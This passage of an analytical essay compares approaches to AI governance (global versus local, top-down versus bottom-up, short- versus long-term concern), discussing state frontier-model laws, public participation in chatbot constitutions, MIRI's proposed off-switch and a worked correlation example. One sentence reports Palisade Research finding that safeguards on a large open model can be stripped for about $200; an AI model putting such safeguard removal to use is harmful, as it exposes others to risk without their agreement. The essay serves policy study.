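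Turobov and colleagues conclude that all four organisations share ten priorities but pursue them with different tools. To reduce bias, for example, APEC favours regulatory sandboxes, where firms try out systems under supervision, while the G20 calls for more varied training data. The researchers call such tools functionally equivalent, meaning they can achieve similar outcomes.

The documents support this conclusion only in part. Of the ten shared priorities, international cooperation is not among APEC's 15 most frequent themes, and work and labour is not among those of ASEAN or the G20. Several others, such as "policy development", are so general that almost any government document on AI would mention them. The documents also record officials' stated intentions, so showing that sandboxes and varied data reduce bias equally well would require measuring bias after governments had used them.

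The idea works least well for data. The African Union says states should control data generated within their national internet infrastructure, because foreign companies could otherwise use it to build products and sell them back to Africans. APEC and the G20 want data to cross borders freely so that firms can innovate. Turobov and colleagues see both positions as rational responses to different economic circumstances, but accept that no single framework can reconcile them. For example, Ghana cannot both keep its health records in the country and let a company export them.

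Iluobe and Selvan looked more closely at Africa and were more critical. They read 35 speeches, press releases and statements issued between 2023 and 2026 by ten governments and the African Union, as well as AI strategies or policy frameworks from 13 countries and the African Union. They coded each document by hand because the collection was too small and varied for computational methods.

All 13 countries' strategies received the highest rating for emphasis on development. Ratings for safety varied much more, with Nigeria and Morocco rated high, four countries medium-high, South Africa medium and six countries low (Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Egypt, Zambia, Benin and Mauritania). Where governments discussed risks, they mostly covered disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. Iluobe and Selvan found little sustained attention to what they call structural safety, which covers risks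 such as concentrated power, weaker democratic accountability and advanced systems that pursue harmful goals.

Leaders' public statements were also sometimes less cautious than their countries' strategies. Ethiopia's strategy was rated medium-high on safety, but its public statements were rated low. Its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026 that "our slumber worries me more than AI".

The tables give only one safety score for each country, so readers can't use them to check the balance between short- and long-term concerns. Some of the classification is debatable. Kenya's strategy discusses data colonialism and the power of technology platforms, which could count as concern about dependence and concentrated power. Language may also have affected the results. Iluobe and Selvan left out some public statements because of translation problems, and five of the six countries with low-rated strategies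 mainly use French or Arabic in government. Morocco does too, but it was rated high.

The two studies describe similar priorities but use different standards to judge them. Turobov and colleagues see attention to development as a sign that governments are solving the problems their people face, while Iluobe and Selvan think it leaves a gap in safety that could lock African countries into technology and rules they didn't choose. Neither study measured what African citizens want, and a government's enthusiasm for AI may not reflect the views of the workers whose jobs the technology affects.

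Both studies still give reasons to doubt that an agenda written by a few rich countries would reflect the concerns of the rest of the world, even if it applied everywhere. Such an agenda could leave out access to computing power, informal work and local languages, which are very important to many governments. Iluobe and Selvan note that only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. The UN Dialogue has been more open. More than half of the written suggestions it received came from Asia and Africa, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. But the number of submissions doesn't show whose proposals governments adopted, and a risk that many governments neglect can still harm their citizens.

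### State laws and pre-emption in the United States

The same contrast appears inside the United States, between the federal government and the states. Three states have passed laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to report incidents within 72 hours, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

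Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028 (law firm Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

Opponents of such laws want pre-emption, in which national law overrides state or local law. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to add a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to a large budget bill, but the Senate rejected it, Common Dreams reports. The vote to remove it was 99 to 1. In an executive order signed in December 2025, President Trump criticized a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" as especially hard on start-ups.

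The three frontier laws are a poor example of that problem. They apply mainly to very large companies, which can fulfill the laws' main duties together. New York gives developers 72 hours after discovering an incident to report it, and California gives them about two weeks, so reporting within 72 hours meets both deadlines. The costs come from differences in definitions and paperwork, and they would grow if many more states passed laws. The laws would conflict directly only if one state required something that another prohibited. The complaint is stronger for start-ups that sell hiring or medical software under many different state laws.

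Supporters of pre-emption have a better argument about authority and values. A catastrophe caused by a frontier model would affect people outside California, and people in Ohio live with the effects of California's rules without voting for its legislators. These are reasons for Congress to pass a national law, but they don't justify blocking state laws while Congress has nothing to replace them with, as the ten-year ban would have done.

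Anthropic confidentially circulated a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. It would have created federal rules for frontier models and overridden some state laws. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and model evaluators would not have needed a licence. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

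The word "patchwork" can support opposite conclusions. Oweke uses it to argue for stronger coordination across borders, while supporters of the ten-year ban used it to argue for fewer rules. Both uses make variety sound like a defect, even where different rules suit different places or let legislators learn which ones work. The Senate still rejected the ban, though the vote alone doesn't show what senators found persuasive.

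People appeal to local control just as selectively. Seventeen Republican governors opposed the ten-year ban because it would have taken away states' power to protect their residents. The White House rejects centralised control of AI at the UN but wants the federal government to restrict what states can do. California defends its right to regulate developers, yet SB 53 overrides new city and county rules on how developers manage catastrophic risk.

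A national law can leave states some authority. Congress could set a minimum standard, or floor, and let states add to it, or it could set a maximum, or ceiling, that states may not exceed. If Congress adopted California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents as a floor, New York could keep its 72-hour rule. If it adopted that deadline as a ceiling, developers in New York would have 12 more days to report.

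## Top-down versus bottom-up governance

The contrast between top-down and bottom-up governance is about who makes the decision, whatever territory it covers. A deadline for reporting AI incidents is top-down whether Congress or New York sets it, because legislators make the rule and companies have to follow it. "Bottom-up" usually sounds like praise, but people use it for at least three arrangements that put different people in charge.

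### Who is at the top and who is at the bottom

In one sense, bottom-up governance means that decisions come from the people AI affects. *When Decentralization Fails*, a Cosmos Institute essay critical of this idea, says the AI Now Institute, DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League want to move authority from companies and regulators to affected communities. DAIR, for example, paid data workers in Kenya, Syria, Venezuela and Germany to document their working conditions.

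In the Center for European Policy Analysis's *How — and who — should govern AI?*, Alina Polyakova, who heads the think tank, suggests that the future may lie in "bottom-up governance, embedded in the models themselves". Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI would write the rules themselves, through the safeguards and permissions they build into AI, because legislators can't foresee what the technology will do.

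Norms can also grow out of practice, a kind of decentralisation that Cosmos Institute prefers. Oncologists learn how a diagnostic tool behaves by using it, their professional body turns that experience into standards, and insurers charge more to clinicians who ignore them. Courts build rules in a similar way when judges settle one dispute at a time and later judges follow their rulings. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares the company's rules for its models to a constitution that needs case law, since no drafter can anticipate every situation.

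The meaning of "top-down" varies just as much. Polyakova uses it for regulation by the state. It can also mean rule by experts, and Cosmos Institute cites Francis Bacon's fictional Salomon's House, whose scholars decided in secret which discoveries to share with their sovereign. In *The New AI Policy Frontier*, Leicht uses "top-down alignment" for an arrangement in which a few developers, under some government oversight, determine how powerful models behave. Anthropic's decisions about what Claude may do are therefore bottom-up in Polyakova's usage but top-down in Leicht's. Both usages make sense, because a company is below the state but above its users.

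Two people can both support bottom-up governance but want opposite rules. Suppose a company offers facial recognition software to a city. A campaigner for community control wants a law that lets residents veto the purchase. An executive who believes in self-regulation opposes that law and would rather the company set its own limits on police use of the software. DAIR and Marc Andreessen differ in much the same way in the manifestos that Oldenburg and Papyshev compared.

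### Local rules from above, global rules from below

San Francisco's 2019 ban on facial recognition by city departments was local but also top-down, because elected officials imposed it on the police. Residents can campaign for such a ban, but the council makes the final decision.

Being close to a government doesn't guarantee influence over it. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes an 11 p.m. council hearing in Texas, held in a nearly empty chamber. When a speaker asked whether there would be an opportunity to weigh in on the issue, the mayor replied that she was doing so at that moment. The speaker then asked whether she was doing so "with any power."

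A bottom-up rule can still be compulsory, because "bottom-up" describes where a rule comes from. A global citizens' assembly, for example, would be bottom-up. An organiser might choose 1,000 people by lottery from every region and pay them to question experts over several months, then have them draft rules on AI companions for children, which governments had promised in advance to adopt. Governments would then have to enforce those rules on billions of people who had no part in writing them.

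### The case for participation

In co-governance, officials and members of the public design and carry out policy together. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation* lists three defining features: the public shares the authority to decide, has some power over the agenda, and stays involved for months or years. By this definition, elections and one-day consultations are not co-governance.

The chapter's best example is the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, where residents decided how to spend more than 10 percent of the annual budget. Each year over 14,000 people attended neighbourhood meetings and 21 larger assemblies. The city legislature approved their choices, and the residents' groups then monitored the spending. According to research the chapter cites, this reduced both corruption and capture, in which an interest group steers public decisions for its own benefit.

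The other examples are weaker. In a US rural development programme, a local liaison helped flood victims in Kentucky seek money for rebuilding, but residents gained no formal power over the grants. The chapter also cites a federal agency that requested public comments on AI in 2024, received 332 and then wrote its own report. By the chapter's definition, that process was consultation rather than co-governance.

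Participation can reveal harms that officials would miss. Even Cosmos Institute accepts that a Kenyan content moderator knows things about the job's psychological toll that an AI ethics researcher at an American university can't. But people who experience a harm may not know how to remedy it or how the remedy would burden others. Cosmos Institute also argues that those who attend design sessions are usually activists, academics and professional participants. Its essay gives no figures, though even in Porto Alegre only about 1 percent of the city's 1.3 million people took part each year. Organisers can choose participants by lottery and pay them, but when a model has users everywhere, they still have to decide which population to draw from.

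People may also accept a rule they dislike if they had a fair chance to shape it. An elected parliament can reply that every adult had a vote in choosing it, while a panel of 1,000 people is accountable to nobody. This is a good argument against replacing legislatures with panels, but a weaker defense of AI companies, which write rules for their users without being elected.

Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that participation isn't enough unless people outside a company can also challenge its decisions. To do that, they need ways to organise, get information that doesn't come from the company, and appeal to someone with separate power. Without official routes, protesters improvise. Activists in San Francisco, for example, have put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars. The main difficulty is that well-funded groups can use the same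 official routes to delay rules that most people want. Cohen and Suzor accept that the right amount of contestation depends on the system. A tool that judges people, for instance, needs different arrangements from one that generates pictures.

### The case for central authority

A regulator with the legal power to do so can order a company to withdraw a dangerous product within a day, whereas co-governance takes months by design. Polyakova sees the state as the slower party, and says that AI capabilities outgrew the EU's AI Act within two years of its adoption in 2024. Both claims can be true, because the first is about emergency orders and the second is about statutes. A legislature can also set a general duty in law and let a regulator update the details.

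Polyakova adds that the Act's focus on risk has held back European AI companies. But according to the same article, the United States leads in computing infrastructure, energy, chips and skilled workers, any of which could help explain why Europe is behind.

Another reason to give decisions to a central body is that it can hire specialists and show them confidential information about a model's weaknesses, which a public assembly could not safely discuss. Cosmos Institute replies that much of the relevant knowledge doesn't exist until people use a system. For example, oncologists treating patients discover how a cancer tool fails, so no regulator can know it beforehand. That is a good reason to involve oncologists, though a central regulator could also require hospitals to report failures.

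Central authorities can enforce their decisions. Some activists want communities to own small, single-task AI models and link them in a federation. Cosmos Institute objects that someone would have to pay for the computing power, set technical standards and settle disputes over data, and that communities relying on voluntary agreement lack the money and legal authority to do so. This objection is strong against a plan to replace companies and regulators altogether, but much weaker against co-governance, in which officials keep their powers and share some decisions.

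The best reply to the enforcement argument is that companies have an incentive to capture a powerful regulator. At a US Senate hearing in 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that AI needed regulation. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation* quotes one account in which the senators seemed happy to let companies draft the rules.

The strongest argument for central authority is that one group's choices can harm people who had no say in them. The chapter describes openly released models as more democratic because they spread power over the technology. But it also cites the non-profit Palisade Research, which found that removing the safeguards from even the biggest model of this kind cost about $200. Anyone who does this puts everyone else at risk without their agreement. Open release therefore lets people alter a model without giving them a shared say in the rules for it.

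Cosmos Institute accepts that states need to coordinate on the security of the most capable models and on thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but considers these a few exceptions. It says most questions are about how people use AI in particular fields. Leicht points out that governments have their own reasons to prefer central control, since decentralised AI would deprive them of ways to intervene. An official's preference for central control is therefore weak evidence that a particular problem requires it.

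### A public vote on a chatbot's rules

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a constitution, a written set of principles for how they should behave. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) asked members of the American public to write an alternative. The team came from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which develops ways for the public to influence technology.

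The 1,002 participants resembled the adult population in age, gender, income and location, but the survey company could not match them to the population by race. Huang and colleagues excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because pilot runs without this filter had produced poor data. This left out people who know little about AI but may still be affected by it.

Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own after 30 votes. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and proposals that a constitution could not put into effect, such as a demand that AI report illegal activity, which left 275 statements.

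To choose among the statements, Huang and colleagues sorted the voters into two groups, each made up of people with similar opinions. For each statement, they estimated the probability that a member of each group would agree, and multiplied the two probabilities. They set the cut-off for this product at 0.723, which gave the public constitution 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's.

Suppose 95 percent of one group and 70 percent of the other agree with a statement. Its score is 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665, which is below the cut-off, so it fails. If the first group contains nine-tenths of the voters, the statement fails despite 92.5 percent support overall. The formula protects a minority from rules it dislikes, but also lets a fairly small minority block rules that almost everyone wants. The voters had no say in the choice of formula or cut-off.

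The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts. The public's version placed more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility, including for people with disabilities, and focused more on what a chatbot should do than on what it should avoid.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The one with the public constitution showed less bias than the other on all nine social dimensions of a standard test and did about as well in mathematics and language. Human raters found the two about equally helpful but slightly preferred the other model on harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53 percent of comparisons. The researchers had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its constitution.

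The public model's answers were also less representative of Americans' political opinions, by two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often. Participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, so a model that followed their wishes would be less likely to express their opinions.

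The exercise had a small visible effect on Anthropic's products. The company said it added one of the public's principles, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Roughly half of the public's 95 ideas were new, so if this was the only addition, Anthropic left out almost all of the new ones.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) lists Anthropic staff and several Claude models as authors and acknowledges external reviewers. Willison (2026) counted 15 named reviewers from outside the company, including two Catholic clergymen. Such reviewers can bring expertise, but they don't represent the public. The members of the public who took part in 2023 helped set the agenda but had no binding authority or continuing role, so the exercise met only one of the three conditions for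 co-governance.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a similar exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. They ranked four possible answers to each of a series of prompts without reading the Model Spec, OpenAI's rulebook for its models. OpenAI then compared their rankings with those of a model that applied the rulebook, and the two agreed about 80 percent of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that it had previously trained the ranking model on data related to human preferences, which may have raised the figure.

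OpenAI adopted some changes, including a clarification that its models may write political content for a broad audience regardless of party or politician, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025). Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular people or groups, and many supported erotica for consenting adults. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI declined to allow tailored political content because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting, and put off allowing erotica until it had done more research.

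OpenAI's refusal on political content was reasonable, because the participants had judged answers one prompt at a time. Someone can like a tailored message without having considered what happens when a campaign sends a different one to each of a million voters. But the company also chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and decided which requests to accept. Cohen and Suzor warn that participation controlled by a company can leave contentious matters off the agenda and serve as public relations. An outside body that could make OpenAI reconsider a refusal would come closer to their idea of separate powers.

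Summaries of public opinion can also hide disagreement. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published the criteria that OpenAI's participants wrote for good answers, and a shorter version that kept up to four compatible criteria per prompt. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some criteria called for relevant Islamic context, and others for no religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The short version included neither, and Hitzig and colleagues caution that it often reflects participants' dominant views.

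### Polycentric governance

Polycentric governance divides authority among several bodies that make their own decisions within limits, so it has no single top or bottom. The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Many of their arrangements failed. In those that lasted, according to Cosmos Institute, the people who used a resource and bore the consequences also governed it. They monitored one another as they worked and had several overlapping ways to enforce the rules, so if one failed, the others still worked.

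Farmers in eastern Spain have shared water in this way for nearly a thousand years. Local associations divide the water within each canal and check that members take only their share. Above them, a water court in Valencia has met every Thursday for at least five centuries to settle disputes between communities. Ostrom called such layers "nested enterprises". She later applied the idea to climate change, arguing that cities, regions and countries should cut emissions in parallel instead of waiting for a global treaty.

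For AI in medicine, Cosmos Institute imagines a licensing body that refuses to certify practices built on unsafe tools, an insurer that adjusts its prices, and a hospital buyer who rejects systems that don't meet professional standards. The state would handle the few dangers that no profession can contain, such as the theft of a frontier model. A developer would then have to satisfy many institutions, which is harder than persuading one regulator. Cosmos Institute admits that this would not reduce a few companies' control over the most powerful models.

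The comparison with irrigation is weakest on who bears the consequences. A farmer who takes too much water damages a system they also need. An oncologist who relies on a faulty tool may suffer professionally, but the patient suffers most, and patients don't belong to the oncologists' professional body. Professions also have their own interests. A reader commenting on the essay pointed out that taxi drivers might call driverless cars unsafe when their real worry is their jobs. Professional bodies could give patients votes on their AI standards, which would bring co-governance into one layer of a polycentric system. Someone would still have to decide which patients get a vote.

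## Whether the three contrasts are linked

Someone who fears human extinction from AI may also want a world authority run by experts, and someone who worries about biased hiring software may want the people it affects to decide how employers use it. These combinations are so familiar that time, level and direction can look like a single dispute. If they were, changing people's minds about one contrast should also change their minds about the others.

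Two positions can be linked logically, statistically or causally. They are linked logically if one entails the other, statistically if they occur together more often than they would by chance, and causally if holding one makes a person or organisation more likely to adopt the other. Two positions reinforce each other only if the causal link runs both ways. For example, fear of extinction would have to make people favour global authority, and support for global authority would have to make them worry more about extinction.

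### Eight combinations

Three contrasts with two poles each give eight combinations. If one position entailed another, some of the eight would be impossible. The table lists a real proposal or initiative for each combination, with a judgement of how well it fits.

| Time | Level | Direction | Example | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term | Global | Top-down | MIRI's international "off-switch" | Close |
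| Long-term | Global | Bottom-up | Marc Andreessen's free markets | Loose, since markets have no set territory |
| Long-term | Local | Top-down | State laws on frontier models, such as California's SB 53 | Close |
| Long-term | Local | Bottom-up | The Montréal Declaration | Loose, since it has little to do with extreme risks and is not a local rule |
| Short-term | Global | Top-down | UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics | Fair, since governments adopted it but it is not binding |
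| Short-term | Global | Bottom-up | Solidarity among data workers in different countries | Loose, since it is a movement and not a set of rules |
| Short-term | Local | Top-down | City bans on police use of facial recognition | Close |
| Short-term | Local | Bottom-up | DAIR's community-led research | Fair, since communities guide research but not law |

The off-switch is a system for shutting down dangerous AI projects. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* describes it as beginning with tracking the relevant hardware and confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites. The system also requires a chain of command that can order restrictions quickly. MIRI also drafted an international agreement in 2025.

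Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, describes UNESCO's recommendation as one of several international efforts to agree on non-binding principles. The Montréal Declaration is a set of ethical principles for AI that researchers published in 2018 after two years of public consultation. Raso (2024), in *Responsible AI*, lists Oakland, California, and Somerville, Massachusetts, among the cities that have banned police from using facial recognition. DAIR supported the launch of an association of data workers in Kenya. In the online chat at the launch, data workers in Italy wrote that the Kenyans had inspired them.

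An entailment between two contrasts would rule out two rows of the table. If long-term concerns entailed global governance, for example, nobody could consistently make a long-term, local proposal, whether top-down or bottom-up. But SB 53 is a long-term, local measure, and it is consistent because a state can require developers to report dangerous incidents even if the worst dangers would cross its borders. The city bans show that neither short-term concerns nor local governance entails bottom-up decisions, and Andreessen's markets show that long-term concerns don't entail top-down ones.

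All three loose fits are bottom-up. This may be partly because governments publish laws and treaties, while informal arrangements leave fewer documents. Schiff also finds that official documents often call for public participation in their mission statements but then leave the work to experts from government and industry.

The combination of long-term, local and bottom-up is the hardest to illustrate, but it is coherent. For example, the residents of a county could vote against a new data centre because they fear that a company will train an uncontrollable model there. Such a vote would be unusual, and it might only move the data centre to another county.

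Even people who share MIRI's fear of extinction need further premises to support an off-switch. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI research agenda, considers three alternatives: light regulation, a US national project, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects. It rejects light regulation partly because some technologies, such as biological weapons, seem much easier to attack with than to defend against. Someone could dispute that claim about technology, fear extinction just as much, and prefer national rules.

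### How often positions occur together

Positions that are logically independent can still occur together in practice. Suppose a researcher classifies 100 statements about AI governance by time and level and gets the following results. The numbers are invented.

| | Global | Local | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Short-term | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Three-quarters of the long-term statements are global, compared with a third of the short-term ones. If time and level were unrelated, half of each group would be global, so 20 long-term statements would be global instead of 30.

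The phi coefficient measures the strength of the association. Its numerator is the product of the two cells that fit the expected pattern (30 and 40) minus the product of the two that break it (10 and 20). Its denominator is the square root of the product of the four row and column totals:

φ = (30 × 40 − 10 × 20) / √(40 × 60 × 50 × 50) = 1,000 / 2,449 ≈ 0.41

Phi is 0 when there is no association, 1 when every long-term statement is global and every short-term statement is local, and −1 when that pattern is reversed. It cannot reach 1 here because 50 statements are global and only 40 are long-term, so at least ten global statements must be short-term. The highest possible value with these totals is about 0.82, twice the value in the example.

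A correlation of 0.41 is useful for prediction but leaves many exceptions. Guessing the level of each statement with no other information would produce about 50 errors, while guessing "global" for every long-term statement and "local" for every short-term one would produce 30.

If the statements were independent, chance would produce a correlation this strong less than once in 10,000 samples, but statements on AI governance are often not independent. For example, one organisation might have written 20 of the 30 long-term, global statements, and the correlation would then mostly reflect that organisation's output.

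The speakers' jobs could also explain the result. If all 50 global statements came from UN officials and all 50 local ones from city councillors, each group might simply be discussing the level at which it works. The correlation would then show that UN officials talk about long-term risk more often than councillors do, but not that worrying about long-term risk makes anyone want global rules. Phi is also the same whichever contrast comes first, so it can't be used to tell the direction of a causal link.

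### Three manifestos

Oldenburg and Papyshev analysed the manifestos of MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR using the idea of a sociotechnical imaginary, a shared vision of a desirable future, and of technology's part in it, that institutions adopt and act on. They use the scholar Sheila Jasanoff's definition, which requires such visions to be "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed".

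They took the three texts to represent people concerned with existential risk, accelerationists, and critical AI scholars. They compared what each text says about the future, the social order, the role of science and technology, and how far people can still change the course of AI.

MIRI's call for global control of a long-term risk and DAIR's call for communities to decide about present harms both fit the familiar pattern. Andreessen's text does not, because it combines a distant, perhaps interstellar, future with decisions by entrepreneurs and markets. In the podcast episode *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) also discuss how technology can support marginalised communities, the people DAIR wants to put in charge.

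With only three texts, the result depends heavily on which ones the researchers pick. If MIRI and Andreessen count as long-term and DAIR as short-term, and only MIRI counts as top-down, the phi coefficient between time and direction is 0.5. Without Andreessen, it would be 1. Adding UNESCO's recommendation, which is short-term and top-down, to the original three would lower it to 0.

Oldenburg and Papyshev selected the three groups because they assess risk in distinct ways, and chose manifesto-style texts from prominent members. This is a sensible way to bring out contrasts, but it probably makes positions look more closely linked than they are among ordinary researchers or officials. The texts also have different purposes. In DAIR's *Research Philosophy*, the "bottom-up approach" concerns which research and researchers the institute supports, not how a legislature should write laws. Fortune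 (2023) reported that Andreessen's manifesto mentions regulation only in a list of enemies that includes "regulatory capture", so readers must infer most of his views on governance from his praise of markets.

Data & Society (2026), a research institute in the same group, shares DAIR's concern about the tech industry's power over communities, but it also wants its evidence to inform policies on AI infrastructure, which gives public authorities a larger role. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe critical AI scholars as favouring regulation and say that these scholars' ideas informed the EU's AI Act. The Act is a central law for 27 countries, so even in their account, concern about present harms doesn't always lead to bottom-up governance.

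MIRI and DAIR are also harder to classify by time horizon than they seem. In *The Problem*, the text that Oldenburg and Papyshev analysed, MIRI is unwilling to rule out AI more capable than any human "in the next year or two". Its concern counts as long-term because of the capability and severity involved, but the AI it describes may arrive soon. DAIR, meanwhile, wants to imagine better futures, including some that seem impossible today.

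Oldenburg and Papyshev's most useful finding is that each text presents the future as almost fixed unless people adopt its remedy. MIRI predicts extinction without an off-switch, Andreessen expects prosperity only from free markets, and DAIR expects inequality to deepen unless communities resist. A reader who accepts both the prediction and the claim that only one remedy will work has to accept that remedy. This can make a combination of positions seem logically necessary when it depends on the second claim, which is much more doubtful.

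Oldenburg and Papyshev call their study a snapshot and don't try to explain how such ideas reach policymakers. By Jasanoff's definition, a vision is an imaginary only if institutions have adopted it, so a manifesto alone can't establish that one exists. The study shows that the three combinations exist, but it can't show how common they are or whether one position leads to another.

### Why one position might lead to another

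The most obvious causal link is from the scale of a harm to the level of authority. If AI could kill everyone, a world authority may seem the natural response. But governments have often not matched authority to scale in this way for other technologies. An air crash usually kills people in one place, but the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, coordinates safety standards with more than 190 countries and audits their safety oversight. Climate change affects the whole world, but under the Paris Agreement countries set their own targets, which most have failed to meet, according to Schiff.

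These cases show that the scale of a harm doesn't determine what governments agree to. They don't refute the argument that global dangers need global authority, and someone could cite the missed climate targets as evidence for it.

Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, instead ties the level of governance to the type of system. Driverless cars that cross borders may need common testing procedures in several countries, while software for one country's public services may not. This reason for international rules depends on where the system operates, not when harm occurs, and it is a short-term reason because driverless cars are already on the roads.

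Global governance and concern about long-term risk would reinforce each other only if global governance also increased that concern. The governments at the UN's Global Dialogue returned most consistently to a present concern, access to AI technology, although an international body needs topics that matter to all its members and human extinction is one.

Urgency can also lead to top-down decisions. In *Take Action*, MIRI asks the international community to install an off-switch "immediately", which would leave little time for citizens' assemblies. However, the same page urges the public to press politicians for action, because leaders respond to their constituents. This would give people some influence over whether governments build the switch, but no formal say in how it works.

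Short-term concerns can also be urgent. Someone wrongly arrested because of faulty software needs help today. If people expect a danger to be decades away, they have more time for consultation, like the two-year consultation for the Montréal Declaration. The effect on participation therefore depends on how soon people expect the harm.

Concern for future generations may be a stronger reason to limit participation, since people who are not yet born can't vote. Stix suggests that an institution developing AI policy might need a mandate that outlasts election cycles and doesn't depend on current political agendas. That would protect it from voters as well as from short-sighted politicians. Few governments have managed anything similar. Stix notes that several tried to appoint commissioners for future generations, but most of these efforts soon failed.

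Shared funders and venues could also bundle positions. A foundation might choose groups that already hold its preferred combination of views, or groups might change their views to win grants. Only in the second case would funding change what the groups believe. MacArthur Foundation's *New Institute to Focus on Community-Rooted AI Research* describes DAIR, which the foundation supports, as designed to counter the influence of large technology companies. If DAIR already had that aim when it applied for money, the grant is an example of selection, though one grant is very little evidence either way.

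MIRI's concern about advanced AI came long before its work on a global agreement. By its own account, it had spent two decades on the technical problems of controlling advanced AI. After ChatGPT's success, it turned to a broad audience and began appearing at major political forums in 2023. It says it started a technical governance programme in 2024 and drafted the international agreement in 2025. This order is consistent with a causal link from time to level, and nothing in it suggests that support for global governance led MIRI to worry about extinction. But ChatGPT may also explain the timing, because it had made politicians and the public more willing to listen.

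### Frameworks with separate dimensions

Some researchers design or compare institutions without starting from the contrast between short- and long-term concerns. Stix, for example, describes new AI institutions along three axes: purpose, geography and capacity. An institution's purpose might be to coordinate other bodies, analyse information, develop policy or investigate whether companies and governments follow the rules. Geography covers its members and jurisdiction, and capacity covers its staff and technical equipment.

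On this scheme, an investigator could work in one country or in 27, and could examine biased benefits software or dangerous frontier models. But the axes are not fully independent, because the capacity an institution needs depends on its purpose and geography. An agency that inspects companies across the EU needs more technical staff than one that arranges meetings between national regulators. Stix doesn't claim the three axes are exhaustive and leaves their overlaps to later research.

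Schiff uses five dimensions:

- central or decentralised authority
- strict or minimal monitoring and enforcement
- adaptable or lasting rules
- private leadership or shared control
- a broad or targeted range of social concerns

None of these dimensions concerns when a harm occurs. But Schiff calls them "highly entangled", because some combinations work better than others or are easier to achieve politically. A framework can list dimensions separately for convenience even if people's positions on them are closely related, so neither scheme is evidence against a statistical link.

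Schiff's comparison of four existing systems is more informative about level and direction. Aviation safety is highly centralised and government-led. The other three are mostly decentralised. Governments, companies and campaigners share control of climate policy, private companies dominate organic food labelling, and technical experts lead open-source software projects. Knowing that authority is decentralised is therefore not enough to work out who has it. Schiff chose the four as possible models for AI governance, so they can't show how often each combination occurs.

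Schiff also notes that arguments about centralisation can stand in for other political disputes, and that preferences can swing back and forth over time. The White House opposes central control at the UN but not over American states. A desire for fewer limits on American companies would explain this much better than a principle about levels of governance. A statistical link between the time and level contrasts could likewise come from a third interest that affects both.

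### Future harms in the Montréal Declaration

Two people who both focus on the future can want very different kinds of authority. Raso, a legal scholar, studied the Montréal Declaration using documents, interviews and observation of the movement for "responsible AI". Raso argues that such initiatives rely on two binaries, one between artificial and natural intelligence and the other between AI's future effects and its past or present ones.

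Raso calls the effect of the second binary "futurizing". The drafters wrote about the responsible "development" of AI, as if the systems did not yet exist. This places their use and any resulting harm in the future, so the duty to deal with harm is postponed too. But governments already use algorithmic tools at borders and in social services. New systems also learn from the records of older ones, so a mistake an agency made ten years ago can end up in their training data.

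Contrasting artificial with natural intelligence makes it harder to assign legal responsibility. The drafters wanted AI decisions that affect a person's life, quality of life or reputation to be justifiable in language the person can understand. But a decision to refuse someone benefits may result from software, a database, a civil servant and an agency's policy together. If the law treats the software as the sole decision-maker, the duty to justify the decision may not extend to an official who entered the wrong income.

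MIRI treats future danger as a reason for immediate and compulsory control. In Raso's account, the Declaration's focus on the future led instead to broad principles without licences, complaints procedures or penalties. Whether someone prioritises short- or long-term concerns therefore doesn't determine how much authority they want, let alone who should have it.

The Declaration is also a weak example of bottom-up governance. Its organisers gathered opinions online and in bookshops, but researchers, mostly from the University of Montréal, directed the sessions. Raso found no experts in race or disability studies on the team. There is no public record of who took part or how far they could dissent.

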